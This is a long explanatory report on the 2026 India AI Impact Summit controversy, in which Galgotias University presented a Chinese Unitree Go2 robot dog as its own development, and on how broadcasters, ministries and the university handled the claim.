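# The Chinese Robot Dog Presented as Indian at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit

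## The summit, the university and the robot

In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a professor from Galgotias, a private Indian university, told the state news channel DD News that the university had developed the robot dog on its stand. She called the robot Orion and credited it to the university's Centre of Excellence, a name Indian universities give to specialised laboratories or training units. The robot was in fact a Unitree Go2, which the Chinese company Unitree Robotics sells online from $1,600. Internet users quickly recognised it. Roy (2026) reported in *India’s AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* that the government ordered the university to take down its stand the next day, and that the university apologised.

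### The summit and the university

The summit was the fourth in a series of international AI meetings. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea and France followed in 2024 and 2025. India was the first host from the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) organised the event under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for funding AI computing power, models, skills and start-ups. More than 20 heads of state and government attended, as did the heads of Google and OpenAI.

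The robot was on display at the India AI Impact Expo, a trade fair held alongside the summit's speeches. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the expo on 16 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. It had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries and drew so many visitors that the organisers extended it by a day, to 21 February. The professor spoke to DD News on the second day, and the university lost its stand on the third, the day before Modi was due to address the visiting leaders.

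The hosts were eager to show the world AI made in India. Since 2020 Modi's government has pursued *Aatmanirbhar Bharat* (Hindi for "self-reliant India"), a policy that favours domestic production over imports. The policy extends to AI and robotics, and *Unitree Robotics is China's no 1 AI firm* (ThePrint, 2026) gives this as one reason the backlash against the university was so harsh. Roy described broader stakes, since India was presenting itself as a global hub for AI and advanced manufacturing and asking investors for billions of dollars on the strength of its credibility and local innovation.

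In AI, "sovereign" refers to self-reliance. A sovereign model is one that a country's own companies or laboratories train and control, so that the country need not depend on a foreign supplier. At the summit, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described India's AI strategy as "frugal, sovereign and scalable", and Alt News (2026) recorded a post, later deleted, in which he praised "Bharat's sovereign models". India did have models of its own. Sarvam AI, an Indian laboratory, launched language models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). BharatGen, a government-backed project, launched a 17-billion-parameter model that handles 22 Indian languages.

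Galgotias University had no part in those models. Suneel Galgotia founded it in 2011 and is still its chancellor. The campus is on the Yamuna Expressway in the Greater Noida area of Uttar Pradesh, south-east of Delhi. Neha Singh, the professor who spoke to DD News, taught communications there.

### The Go2 and its prices

Unitree launched the Go2, the successor to the Go1 robot dog, on 12 July 2023, according to The Sunday Guardian. It is about the size of a medium-sized dog. Unitree's product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*, lists the standing robot as 70 cm long, 31 cm wide and 40 cm high, with a weight of about 15 kg including the battery. The body is made of aluminium alloy and hard plastic. Twelve motors move the legs, one at each hip, thigh and calf.

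The robot finds its way with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing the reflections of a laser. Unitree designed the lidar in-house and mounted it where a dog's mouth would be. It scans a full circle around the robot and detects objects as close as 5 cm.

The robot comes in four versions, all the same size and with the same number of motors. Unitree publishes prices, before tax and freight, for the Air, the Pro and the X, but buyers have to request a quotation for the Edu, the version for laboratories and developers. *Autonomous Navigation of Quadrupeds Using Coverage Path Planning with Morphological Skeleton Map*, a 2025 paper by Becoy, Khomenko and colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, lists the Edu at $12,500. That is cheap for the field. The paper lists Spot, the robot dog from the American company Boston Dynamics, at $74,500.

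| Version | Price | Top speed in ordinary use | Load | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | $1,600 | 2.5 m/s | about 7 kg | 1–2 hours |
| Pro | $2,800 | 3.5 m/s | about 8 kg | 1–2 hours |
| X | $4,500 | 3.7 m/s | about 8 kg | 1–2 hours |
| Edu | on request ($12,500 in Becoy and colleagues) | 3.7 m/s | about 8 kg | 2–4 hours |

This range explains why news reports disagreed about the robot's price. Roy gave the starting price of $1,600, which is for the Air. Other reports, such as Moneylife's *AI Expo*, gave $2,800, the price of the Pro. Unitree shows the higher figure on the Go2's page in its online shop, and reporters probably took it from there.

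NDTV (2026) and ThePrint both gave an Indian price of Rs 2–3 lakh (Rs 200,000–300,000). This again looks like the Pro, since The Sunday Guardian converted the dollar prices to about Rs 1.45 lakh for the Air and Rs 2.3–2.55 lakh for the Pro. But shipping could bring an Air into the same range. Unitree's shop charges $399–$1,000 for shipping, which at the same exchange rate raises the Air's price to roughly Rs 1.8–2.4 lakh before any import duty. The reported prices therefore don't show which version Galgotias University had bought, and the version matters because it determines how much a buyer can do with the robot.

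### What there is to develop in a robot dog

A university that says it "developed" a robot dog could mean several kinds of work, some far harder than others. Most of the hard work is already done when someone buys a Go2.

The first part of the robot is its body, which includes the frame, the battery, the sensors and, most importantly, the motors. A leg motor has to be strong enough to catch the robot when it stumbles, yet light enough for the robot to carry twelve of them. The strongest in the Go2 produces about 45 newton-metres of torque (turning force). Unitree builds its own motors and sensors, as ThePrint noted, and a buyer contributes nothing to the body.

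Next comes the software that keeps the robot on its feet. Many times a second, a program has to read the state of the body and decide what angle each of the twelve joints should take. Unitree trained the Go2's more advanced gaits in computer simulation and ships them with the robot. Researchers can write their own replacement, and some do. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), a research team trained its own walking program in simulation and then ran it on a Go2 Edu. The program sent each joint a target angle 50 times a second. A simple controller on the robot then turned the targets into pushes from the motors, by a rule that engineers usually write like this:

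torque = *k*p × (target angle − actual angle) − *k*d × speed of the joint

The team set *k*p to 25 and *k*d to 0.5. A joint at rest a tenth of a radian (about six degrees) short of its target therefore gets a push of 2.5 newton-metres. The *k*d term acts as a brake to stop the leg swinging past the target. The team tried the program on flat ground, on a ramp and on turf with soft cones hidden underneath, running 15 trials of each setting on each surface. A laboratory that has done this can fairly say that it taught the robot to walk, although Unitree made the legs.

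A buyer's own programs control the robot through a software development kit, or SDK, which provides the commands they can use. Unitree describes two levels of command in the kit for its older robots, and says that the Go2's kit serves a similar purpose. At the low level, a program moves single joints, as the walking program above did. At the high level, it sets the speed at which the robot should move, and Unitree's software calculates the leg movements.

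Most people who program a Go2 need only its high-level commands. *ROS2 Control*, the University of Southampton's guide for users of its Go2, describes how to send the robot a forward speed and a turning speed, and how to read back its position and lidar scans. These users cannot access the robot's internal controller because Unitree locked it, and Southampton's staff asked for the password but did not get it.

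The Southampton guide also lists 17 ready-made actions, including a wave, a stretch, two dances and a pose in which the robot sits back and draws a heart with its front legs. The guide calls them "more of a gimmick" and recommends using the buttons on the handheld controller to see them. Someone who has never written code can therefore make a Go2 wave at a trade fair.

The remaining work is in applications, the programs that give the robot something useful to do. A university with a modest budget can most easily do something new in this area. Becoy and colleagues mention one group that connected a Go2 Edu to OpenAI's GPT-4o so that the robot could carry out spoken instructions, and another that trained one to find its way through narrow pipes with a depth camera.

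### Which versions a buyer can program

Whether a buyer can write such applications depends on the version. Becoy and colleagues state that only the Edu allows software development, and Unitree directs customers who need programming or SDK access to its Edu sales team. The X appears neither in the Delft group's list nor in RobotShop's *Unitree GO2 Robot Comparison* (2025), a reseller's guide from January of that year, so it is probably a later addition. RobotShop's *Unitree Go2 X Robotic Dog* describes it as a cut-down Edu that uses the same SDK but lacks the extra Nvidia computer and the dock for adding hardware, but the specifications on the same page list its support for development as "Partial".

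The Air and the Pro have no official SDK access. They come with graphical programming, in which the user typically arranges commands in sequence on a screen. That is enough for a beginners' class, but it would not be enough for work that a research laboratory would publish under its name.

### What a university could truthfully claim

The Delft paper is a good example of honest credit. The group bought a Go2 Edu and wanted it to explore every part of a building by itself, scanning as it went.

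Its method starts with the lidar, which returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. The group's software reduces this to a flat outline of the obstacles, and SLAM Toolbox, an existing open-source program, turns the outlines into a floor plan as the robot moves. The group's own map reader then treats every unexplored patch of the plan as wall, smooths out noise, keeps only the largest open area and trims its edges so that the robot will stay clear of the walls. It thins this area to a line one pixel wide, which runs roughly down the middle of each corridor. Points along this line become the places the robot must visit, and a planner puts them into an efficient order.

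Another open-source program, Nav2, steers the robot to each point in turn, while a control program from the group switches it between travelling and scanning. The robot receives speed commands, so Unitree's software still controls how it walks.

Over five runs in an indoor space without obstacles, the robot reached 86.5% of its target points. The main problem was that the floor plan drifted out of alignment with the building.

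The group claimed the route planning, the control program and an extended interface connecting them to the robot as its own work. It named Unitree as the robot's maker and credited the mapping and steering programs to the people who wrote them. A university that had bought a Go2 and done a similar project could truthfully have told a television reporter that Unitree made the robot and the university wrote the software that decides where it goes.

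Wipro, a large Indian IT company, says it did more or less this at the expo, where it showed what looked like the same robot under the name TJ. The Wire (2026), citing BusinessLine, reported that people familiar with the demonstration said it was about InspectAI, Wipro's software for inspecting industrial sites, and not about the robot. A Wipro representative told reporters that TJ could go where it was too risky to send people and could detect problems such as rust. Wipro was still criticised online. Company sources replied, in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Robodog Row* (2026), that Wipro was a software company and had never claimed to make hardware. Both exhibitors had renamed a Chinese robot, but Galgotias University's professor had also made a claim to DD News about who built it.

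## What was claimed at the stand and how it was disproved

Neha Singh spoke to DD News on Tuesday 17 February, and that evening the university admitted on X that it had bought the robot from Unitree.

### The interview with DD News

The robot waved at the camera and sprang up on its hind legs while Singh introduced it, according to Eastern Eye's *Chinese-made Unitree robot dog at India AI summit sparks controversy* (2026). Singh told the reporter, "You need to meet Orion," and said it had "been developed by the centres of excellence at the Galgotias University."

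Other outlets transcribed that sentence slightly differently. ThePrint's *Galgotias takes a U-turn on Chinese robodog* (2026) has "Centre of Excellence" in the singular, and NDTV's *Galgotias University AI Summit* (2026) has "centre of excellences". All three versions have the disputed word "developed". Singh argued the next day that developing something doesn't mean designing and manufacturing it. That distinction can be valid, since a university can develop software for a robot it has bought, but she had said that the centres developed "this", meaning the robot in front of the camera. She didn't mention Unitree or a purchase in any of the passages that reporters quoted, so a viewer had no reason to think that anyone else had made the robot.

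Newslaundry's *From Orion to TJ* (2026) reports that university staff also told Press Trust of India (PTI), the country's largest news agency, that the university had "developed" the robot. The article quotes only that one word, so it is hard to tell how close this statement was to the one made to DD News.

Ganguly, in *Galgotias University responds to controversy*, paraphrases Singh as saying that Orion could carry out surveillance and monitoring and roamed freely across the campus. LatestLY (2026) adds working in tight or difficult spaces to the claimed abilities, and lists moonwalks and somersaults among the moves on show.

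Robot dogs are commonly used for surveillance and inspection, but it is unclear how much of this the university had made possible itself. "Roams freely" could describe a robot that patrols alone using software written on campus, or one that somebody steers with the handheld controller. The press reports from the stand describe only tricks, and at least one of these, the wave, comes with the robot.

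Singh then claimed that no private university before Galgotias had been "investing more than Rs 350 crore" in AI, and said that the campus had a separate block for data science and AI.

### The university's press release

The university released its own account of the expo on the same Tuesday. The copy in Lokmat Times' *Galgotias University Pavilion Emerges as a Key Attraction at AI Impact Summit* (2026) is time-stamped 14:20. News reports do not give the time of the interview, so it is unclear which came first. But the release covers Monday, which means the university was already showing the robot under the name Orion the day before Singh's interview made it famous.

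NewsVoir, a press-release distributor, supplied the text to news agencies. Newslaundry noted that PTI ran it. ANI, another Indian agency, also ran it, labelled it an advertorial and disclaimed responsibility for the contents.

ThePrint's *Galgotias University Pavilion Emerges as a Key Attraction at AI Impact Summit* (2026) reproduces the ANI version in full. In the only passage about the robot, the university called Orion "a major crowd puller", spelled out the name as "Operational Robotic Intelligence Node", and wrote that it had "interacted live with delegates and demonstrated applied robotics and intelligent systems integration". The university did not say anywhere in the release who had built the robot, so Prabal was wrong on that point to write in *AI Impact Summit* that the release made "similar false claims" to those on DD News.

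The wording was still misleading. Elsewhere in the release, the university named Nvidia as the company behind its supercomputer and said that students had developed the apps from its iOS centre, but it gave the robot a new name and did not identify its maker. It also presented the stand as a showcase of its "Rs. 350+ crore Artificial Intelligence ecosystem" and quoted its chief executive, Dhruv Galgotia, on the value of summits for demonstrating "not just vision but capability". A reader who had never seen a Go2 would probably have concluded that the university had built Orion.

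The passage's phrase "systems integration" usually means getting separate components, made by anyone, to work together. It is the closest thing in the text to a description of the university's contribution. The university did not explain which components it had integrated.

### What is known of the Rs 350 crore

Rs 350 crore is Rs 3.5 billion, or nearly $39 million at the time. The university had been advertising the figure for two weeks before Singh repeated it. It said in a 4 February release, which survives as The Wire's *Galgotias University Places a INR 350+ Crore Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, that it had "invested and deployed" more than that amount, and called this the largest AI investment by a private Indian university.

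The February release gives some idea of where the money was supposed to have gone. In it, the university described a new AI complex and a DGX H200, an Nvidia server with eight of the company's AI chips, and listed Centres of Excellence set up with Nvidia, Tata Technologies, HCLTech and IIT Mandi, a public engineering institute. The university did not give prices for any of these, state the period of the spending or mention a robot.

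It is unclear whether the university had already spent the money. "Invested and deployed" implies that it had, but Singh said "investing". *The making of Galgotias* (Goyal, 2026) uses the same tense when describing a half-page advertisement that ran in the Economic Times on 19 February, after the university had lost its stand.

Sources other than the university's publicity account for only small parts of the Rs 350 crore total. CRN India's *India’s first AI learning centre launched at Galgotias University* describes an AI laboratory, built with HP and Intel, that cost Rs 23 crore, less than 7% of the total. An interview about the laboratory in Electronics For You mentions an investment of around Rs 20 crore in HP-backed equipment over two years. The two figures probably cover much of the same hardware, so adding them would count it twice. The interview also describes HP as "contributing to"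 the investment, so the university may be including its partners' money in its total.

The interview also gives a value of over ₹840 million (Rs 84 crore), four times the whole HP-backed investment, for three servers with fairly modest graphics chips. This is probably a slip for Rs 84 lakh, a hundredth of the amount, so it would be unwise to count it towards the Rs 350 crore.

The university also reports some of its spending to the education ministry for the official Indian rankings. NIRF's *Data Submitted by Institution for India Rankings '2025'* (2025) lists about Rs 10.1 crore for engineering laboratory equipment and software in the latest year covered. Rs 350 crore is about 35 times as much. This doesn't disprove the claim, because the university may have spent the money later, and a new building would not appear under laboratory equipment.

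The university could have afforded an outlay of Rs 350 crore if it spread the cost over several years or borrowed. Goyal cites estimates by the credit rating agency Infomerics that the society running the university had an operating income of about Rs 484 crore in 2024 and earned Rs 172 crore before interest, tax and depreciation. The outlay would take roughly two years of those earnings. Goyal also shows that the society borrowed heavily during its early expansion. Nobody outside the university can check the Rs 350 crore figure without a breakdown.

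Singh had given Rs 350 crore as the university's investment in AI as a whole, but some critics made the claim sound more absurd than it was. One X user, in a post that The Wire reproduced, wrote that the university claimed to have spent the full amount on the robot. A Go2 would account for less than a ten-thousandth of that sum, even at Rs 3 lakh, the top of the reported Indian price range.

### How viewers recognised the Go2

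The interview spread on X that Tuesday, and observers identified the robot as a Unitree Go2 within a few hours, according to ThePrint. They could recognise it from the many pictures Unitree publishes, because the lidar gives the Go2 an unusual face.

The Tribune's *Showstopper Chinese robot dog triggers row over ownership* reports that robotics enthusiasts circulated Unitree's product videos and catalogue images. Other users put frames of Orion next to pictures of the Go2, and BestMediaInfo (2026) reports that criticism grew through the day as these comparisons spread. Several posts also gave a price of $2,800, so doubters could look for the product in a shop. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, later published its own side-by-side comparison.

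Newslaundry noticed the characters "O2", presumably part of the name Go2, on the left side of the head of Wipro's robot, TJ. Newslaundry did not report whether Orion had the same marking. The marking therefore supports the identification of TJ, but helps identify Orion only to the extent that the two robots looked the same.

Pictures alone could not have ruled out a very faithful copy, but the university confirmed the maker on Tuesday evening, when it wrote on X of "the recently acquired Robodog from Unitree" and added that it had not built the robot. In the passages that The Wire and others quoted, the university named the company but not the model, so the identification as a Go2 still depends on the pictures. The robot in them matched a product Unitree was selling at the time closely enough to support that identification.

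It is unclear who first identified the robot as a commercial product. News reports reproduce several posts from 17 February that did so, including one from China Pulse, an English-language account about China, and others from accounts called OffsideX and Amock_. The reports give the date of each post but not the time. China Pulse began its post with "JUST IN", which suggests that the account was quick but doesn't prove that it was first.

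The press accounts also disagree about who identified the robot. LatestLY credits "several Chinese and Eurasian media outlets". Prabal says the clips went viral first, and Chinese accounts then noticed and amplified them. The second version seems more likely, since Amock_ was already citing DD News's coverage and reminding readers of the university's past, as someone who follows Indian news would. But Prabal gives no times either, so the question remains open.

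### The soccer drone

Another exhibit was also in doubt. Elsewhere in the DD News interview, Singh presented what she called "India's first drone soccer arena". In drone soccer, two teams fly small drones in ball-shaped cages, and each scores when its striker flies through the opponents' goal. According to *Drone soccer*, a page from the FAI, the world governing body for air sports, the game began in Korea in 2016 and became an official air sport in 2019.

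Singh's claim about the drone was much vaguer than her claim about Orion. The Wire quotes a university employee, whom Alt News identifies as Singh, as saying that "from the end-to-end engineering to the application" the university had "a simulation lab to an application arena". Alt News took this to mean that the university had done all the engineering itself. The Wire went further and reported a claim to have built a soccer drone from scratch. The quoted words don't quite amount to that claim and could also describe a course in which students learn to assemble a drone, practise in a simulator and then fly in the arena, although a television viewer could easily have understood them as The Wire did.

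Alt News ran a reverse image search and found a product called the "Striker V3 ARF Semi-Assembled" set on the website of Helsel Group, a South Korean company that specialises in drone sports. ARF is hobbyists' shorthand for "almost ready to fly", meaning that the buyer finishes assembling the aircraft. Social media users named the same model, which The Wire says costs around Rs 40,000 in India.

This match is weaker than the one for the robot dog. Alt News claimed only "close resemblances", and resemblance is weaker evidence for a soccer drone because every maker has to fit much the same parts into a round cage that meets the sport's rules. Neither Alt News nor The Wire reported a Helsel marking on the drone, a purchase record, or an admission like the one the university made about Unitree. The Week's *Who runs Galgotias University?* (2026) quotes a university representative as saying that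 "the product is being developed with more enhanced features". That sounds like an improvement to something that already existed, but it does not show whose product it was.

The drone was probably Helsel's. If so, whoever finished the kit did some assembly, which is far less than end-to-end engineering. The match doesn't show whether the arena was the first in India, as Singh also claimed, and neither Alt News nor The Wire checked that claim.

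### The reaction in China

The story reached Chinese audiences in more than one way. On 17 February, China Pulse wrote on X that an Indian university had presented the Unitree Go2 "as their own innovation" at the summit, which was a fair summary of what Singh had said. Most of its readers were probably abroad, because China blocks X.

According to Asianet Newsable, a second China Pulse post alleged that Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had himself said the robot was Indian. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, labelled this false on Wednesday, and Business Today (2026) quotes it as saying that he had "nowhere stated" this. Vaishnaw had shared pictures of the robot in his post about "Bharat's sovereign models", but the known text of that post does not describe the robot as Indian.

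Inside China the story spread on Weibo, the country's nearest equivalent to X. StratNews Global's *Robotic Dog, Borrowed Bite* (2026) reports that Global Times, a state-run newspaper, promoted it under a hashtag about an Indian university "exposed for buying Unitree robotic dog" and passing it off as self-developed. The hashtag passed nine million views within two hours and reached the top of Weibo's trending list.

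The Spring Festival helped the story spread in China, because many people were off work and on their phones. One popular comment welcomed "a laughing news" on the second day of the Lunar New Year, 18 February. Users on X had identified the robot a day earlier, which fits the view that Global Times amplified an exposure that had begun elsewhere.

According to StratNews Global, an Indian outlet, many commenters treated the affair as proof of China's technological dominance, and some argued that Chinese firms had overtaken American ones such as Boston Dynamics. The outlet objected that China still depends on the Dutch company ASML for the most advanced chip-making machines and on Western engines for its airliners. Those weaknesses are real but have little to do with robot dogs. The commenters had a stronger case there, since an Indian university had chosen a Unitree robot as a showpiece. That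 choice is some evidence that Unitree's robots are well priced and easy to obtain, but it doesn't show that their engineering is better than Boston Dynamics'.

The Week's *From 'Orion' to Unitree Go2* (2026) reports that Chinese news outlets called the episode an "embarrassing attempt at plagiarism", but does not name the outlets. On 19 February, 美国创业者 (2026), a Weibo user whose name means "American entrepreneur", posted a Chinese translation of a Reuters report. The translation mistakenly has Singh crediting the robot to the University of Calcutta, a public university that had nothing to do with it.

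## How broadcasters and government accounts spread the claim

DD News reported Singh's remark, the IT ministry reposted part of the report, and the IT minister shared footage of the robot with a caption praising Indian AI. All three later deleted their posts.

### The DD News report

DD News is a state channel, so many viewers would assume that it had checked its reports about a government event. According to Newslaundry, its reporter at the stand, Tapas Bhattachary, never tried to find out whether the robot was for sale online. He called it a "cute little robot" and went through the university's iOS apps, a 3D printer, a drone and some student start-ups. He then concluded that universities like this one were preparing students "to take India forward to becoming Viksit Bharat by 2047". Viksit Bharat, Hindi for "developed India", is the Modi government's slogan for its development goal for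 2047, the centenary of India's independence.

Newslaundry also attributes the description of the robot as "quite naughty" to Bhattachary, while Eastern Eye attributes it to Singh. Perhaps both said it. Bhattachary's closing line shows that he had accepted the university's account of itself and was enthusiastically repeating it.

The reporter could have asked Singh who made the motors, or which part of the robot the university had developed. Singh would then have had to name Unitree, admit that she didn't know, or make a much more specific false claim. A reporter on a crowded show floor may not think of such questions, but DD News also posted a clip of the robot on X (The News Minute, 2026), and whoever posted it could have run an image search first. Fortune (2026) describes the Go2 as widely used in research and education, so a robotics laboratory could probably have identified it over the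 phone.

DD News deleted the clip the same day. Mohammed Zubair, a co-founder of Alt News, pointed this out in a 17 February post that The Wire reproduced. The News Minute and Prabal both write that the channel acted "quietly". Deleting the clip stopped it spreading from that account but didn't correct it for people who had already seen it. The evidence remained because other users had copied the video and Alt News included it in its fact-check.

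Bhattachary responded to the row by saying that if one exhibitor out of hundreds "wasn't being upfront about their innovation", he would not give up on India's young innovators, Eastern Eye reported. That is a reasonable point about the expo but a weak defence of his own report, because it blames only the exhibitor and leaves out his failure to check.

### The posts by the ministry and the minister

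The IT ministry's official X account posted a video containing a segment of the DD News report. The ministry later deleted it, but Alt News linked to an archived copy.

The ministry could have checked the claim more easily than DD News. It had organised the summit where the university was exhibiting, so an official could have visited the stand or asked for a document showing who had designed the robot. The staff who ran the ministry's account may have assumed that the state broadcaster had already checked, and people who saw the ministry's post could then have assumed that the ministry had.

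The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, shared a video that also showed the robot. According to The News Minute, his caption began, "Bharat's sovereign models are performing well on global benchmarks." He then called the success of the "sovereign stack" a significant achievement "for our engineers and innovators".

It is unclear from reports whether his footage came from DD News, so he may not have relied on the channel. Either way, his staff could have checked whether each shot in the video showed something Indian. They may have included the robot because language models, the subject of the caption's first sentence, are hard to film.

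X users attached a community note to Vaishnaw's post about the robot. X displays these short, user-written corrections under a post if raters who usually disagree with one another find them helpful. The post later disappeared, and Moneylife reports that Vaishnaw deleted it as the controversy intensified.

Two months later, the government proposed changes to its internet rules that could give it a say over such notes when they concern news and current affairs. Newslaundry's *Note to self* (2026), citing the Hindustan Times, reports that when asked whether this would include a note correcting a minister, an official said it "potentially could". The article does not mention the robot, but the note on Vaishnaw's post was such a correction.

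### Whether Vaishnaw called the robot Indian

On 18 February the fact-checking unit of the Press Information Bureau (PIB) ruled that the China Pulse post about Vaishnaw was false. According to IANS's *No, Ashwini Vaishnaw did not call Chinese robot ‘Indian’*, the post claimed that he had called the robot Indian at a public event.

The unit was probably right on that narrow point. The News Minute, Alt News and Prabal criticised the official handling of the affair, and all three cite Vaishnaw's post on X but no spoken remark. The ruling, as Asianet Newsable reproduced it, does not mention the post. The unit therefore rejected the accusation that Vaishnaw had *stated* that the robot was Indian, without considering whether he had implied it.

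Without the video, the caption supports the government. A "model" here is a trained AI program such as Sarvam's, and a "benchmark" is a standard test that developers use to compare models, so the term does not describe waving at a camera. "Stack" is a looser term for all the layers of technology behind an AI product, from chips and data centres up to applications, and a robot could count as an application. But the caption does not mention a robot or Galgotias University.

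The critics read the caption together with the pictures. Prabal, writing in National Herald, a newspaper linked to the opposition Congress party, described the post as a reel "with the robodog" on which the minister had commented approvingly. John Brittas, a Communist member of parliament quoted by Alt News, said Vaishnaw had promoted the robot. Someone who watched the robot perform while reading about the achievements of "our engineers and innovators" could easily have taken it for one of those achievements.

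How far the caption implied that the robot was Indian depends on how much of the video showed it. The News Minute describes a video of the event that included a clip of the robot. If that is right, the caption could have been about Indian AI in general, with the robot as one of several illustrations. Prabal and Moneylife mention only the robot, and if it filled the video, it is hard to see what else the caption could have been about. The News Minute's description is the most specific, which slightly favours Vaishnaw. Even so, somebody had chosen a Chinese product to illustrate a message about self-reliance. Critics had good grounds for calling the post misleading, but not for saying that Vaishnaw knew where the robot came from.

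His deletion of the post doesn't settle the question, since he would have wanted it gone either way. When he spoke to reporters on Wednesday, he said the government had acted against any wrongdoing, and he asked people to look at the other good AI on show. He did not mention his own post in the remarks that Free Press Journal and Moneylife quote.

The fact-checkers were also not independent of Vaishnaw. IANS notes that he was minister for information and broadcasting as well as for IT and railways. The PIB comes under the information and broadcasting ministry, as does the public corporation that runs Doordarshan. A unit of one of his own ministries was therefore judging a complaint about him, though this is not evidence that he influenced the ruling.

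The unit's remit helps explain why it addressed China Pulse's claim but not Singh's. PIB (2026) reports that the unit received 275,638 public queries from April 2020 to the end of July 2026. It treated only 79,259 of them as "actionable", meaning that they concerned the Government of India. A question about whether a private university had built a robot would normally fall outside that remit, although a question about the ministry's post might not.

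State radio carried the ruling that night. News On AIR's *Govt Refutes Claim about Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw’s statement at AI Summit* (2026) ends with the government urging citizens to verify news before believing or sharing it. The IT ministry had apparently shared the DD News segment without verifying it.

### Wipro's robot dog

Wipro's demonstration could easily have led to the same kind of misunderstanding without the company making a false statement. Varun Dubey, its head of innovation, presented TJ and described what it could do, but LatestLY and Newslaundry both noted that he did not say Wipro had developed the robot.

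PTI captioned its video "its 'dog robot'", which could mean that Wipro had made the robot or only that it owned it. News18 India ran a Hindi headline calling the "TJ dog" the hit of the conference, and described the robot's abilities without reporting where it came from, according to Newslaundry. NDTV introduced the robot on X as "a robot that walks like a dog and thinks like an engineer".

NDTV had used almost the same phrase the day before about another exhibitor. *At India AI Summit, A Robot That Walks Like Dog* described a robot dog "developed" by Tata Consultancy Services, another large Indian IT company, to inspect factories and building sites. NDTV reported that if the robot detected a drop in pressure in a compressor, it would go and check the power supply before alerting a technician. That behaviour depends on software, which the company may well have written. NDTV did not report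 who had made the body, so the article doesn't show whether this robot was imported too.

In each case, a reporter could have asked who made the hardware and what the exhibitor had added. For Wipro, the answers would have led to a more informative story about an Indian company fitting its inspection software to a robot it had bought.

Bizz Buzz's *Wipro distances from robot dog row* (2026) reports that Wipro denied having claimed to develop the robot. Company sources said that Wipro was a software company without a full robot of its own and that its case was "completely different" from the university's, according to an IANS report carried by Free Press Journal.

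Wipro's publicity before the expo supports this defence. Its summit page (Wipro, 2026) called InspectAI a "Visual Inspection System" that detects defects early, and listed it among the live demonstrations. The Wire also quotes the company's description of InspectAI as software that can take data from drones, magnetic crawlers (machines that cling to steel surfaces) and various cameras. A robot dog would be another way to carry a camera. But the summit page also advertised a demonstration called "PhysicalAI: Engineering & Robotics" and did not name a robot maker. Visitors who saw a robot with a Wipro name could have been misled, even if Wipro didn't intend it.

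The government let Wipro keep its stand, and the reports on the dispute include no official reason. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, did explain why Galgotias University had to leave. He says in Khaleej Times' *Chinese-made robodog sparks furor at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that exhibitors should follow some code "so that inauthentic behaviour is not promoted". Wipro had the better case by that standard, because it had renamed a robot but had not said that it built it.

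Krishnan also said that he was not deciding who was right or wrong and that "we just don't want the controversy", according to Alt News. This reason separates the two exhibitors less clearly, because Wipro was causing controversy too, though much less of it. The difference in what the two exhibitors had claimed is still enough to explain the decision. Wipro is one of India's best-known companies, and its executive chairman, Rishad Premji, was due to give an address at the summit, but there is no evidence that this protected it.

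### Newslaundry's criticism of the media

Newslaundry argued that the "bigger story" was that much of the media failed to check the claim. It said the affair exposed a system in which reporters do not question the word "developed" and "press releases become reportage". It cited the DD News report, the university's press release that PTI ran, and the coverage of TJ.

The best evidence for this argument is that checking the claim would have taken little effort. People on X who had no access to the stand identified the Go2 within hours, using pictures anyone could find. Reporters had access to the stand and could have asked about the robot.

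The examples are not equally bad, however. DD News broadcast a false statement about who had built the robot. The university used misleading wording about Orion in the release PTI ran, but the passage Newslaundry quotes does not say who had built the robot. Reporters covering TJ left out an important fact about the robot, but its exhibitor had not claimed to have made it. Newslaundry's line that "the same Chinese robot was baptised twice" blurs these differences, and there were actually two robots, on two stands.

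The media's failure seems no larger than the university's. The university had bought the robot and had the means to know who made it, whereas the reporters believed what they heard. The media were responsible for how far the claim spread, but they share that responsibility with the IT ministry, which reposted the DD News segment and could have checked it more easily than most newsrooms.

Newslaundry returned to the subject in a video episode, *The Galgotiyapa of TV news*, and blamed a system that "rewards loyalty over scrutiny". Bhattachary's use of a government slogan on a state channel fits that explanation. A light feature about Wipro offered little chance to show political loyalty, so the coverage of TJ needs a simpler explanation, which is that a dancing robot makes good television.

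PTI and NDTV both later covered the exposure of Orion, so their audiences could learn where that robot came from. But follow-up reports don't necessarily reach the people who saw the earlier coverage, and they are not the same as an outlet correcting its own story.

Newslaundry's video episode also criticised the later coverage. Television channels that had praised the university's AI work turned to "prime-time takedowns" of it, and the rest of the expo got little attention. Newslaundry's team went to the summit and found Indian groups building AI tools for hospitals, farmers and people who use Indian languages.

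## The university's explanations

Between Tuesday evening and Thursday, the university and its staff gave several inconsistent explanations. The university first wrote that it had never claimed to have built the robot. About a day later it apologised because its representative had given false information.

### The denial of 17 February

In its statement on X naming Unitree, the university also called the robot "a classroom in motion" that students were experimenting with. It then answered the accusation: "Galgotias has not built this robodog, neither have we claimed."

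The first half of that sentence is true, but the denial in the second half is hard to defend after what Singh had told DD News the same day. Alt News called it "a plain falsehood". The university could have replied that Singh said "developed", not "built", but few viewers would have drawn that distinction, and she was speaking from the university's own stand.

X users attached a community note to the denial. According to *'Sovereign Model' Or Imported Robot?* (Sam, 2026), they called the denial "incorrect and misleading" because the university had renamed the robot Orion and described it as its own team's work. BestMediaInfo describes a much ruder note, which accused the university of harming India's reputation. Users can propose several notes on one post, so both reports may be right.

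Most of the statement explained why a university would buy a foreign robot. Outlook Business' *Galgotias University Expelled From India AI Summit Amid Chinese Robodog Controversy* (2026) quotes the university as saying it wasn't "importing technology" but "inspiring transformation". According to BestMediaInfo's summary, the university planned for students to study technologies from around the world, improve on them and eventually create their own in India.

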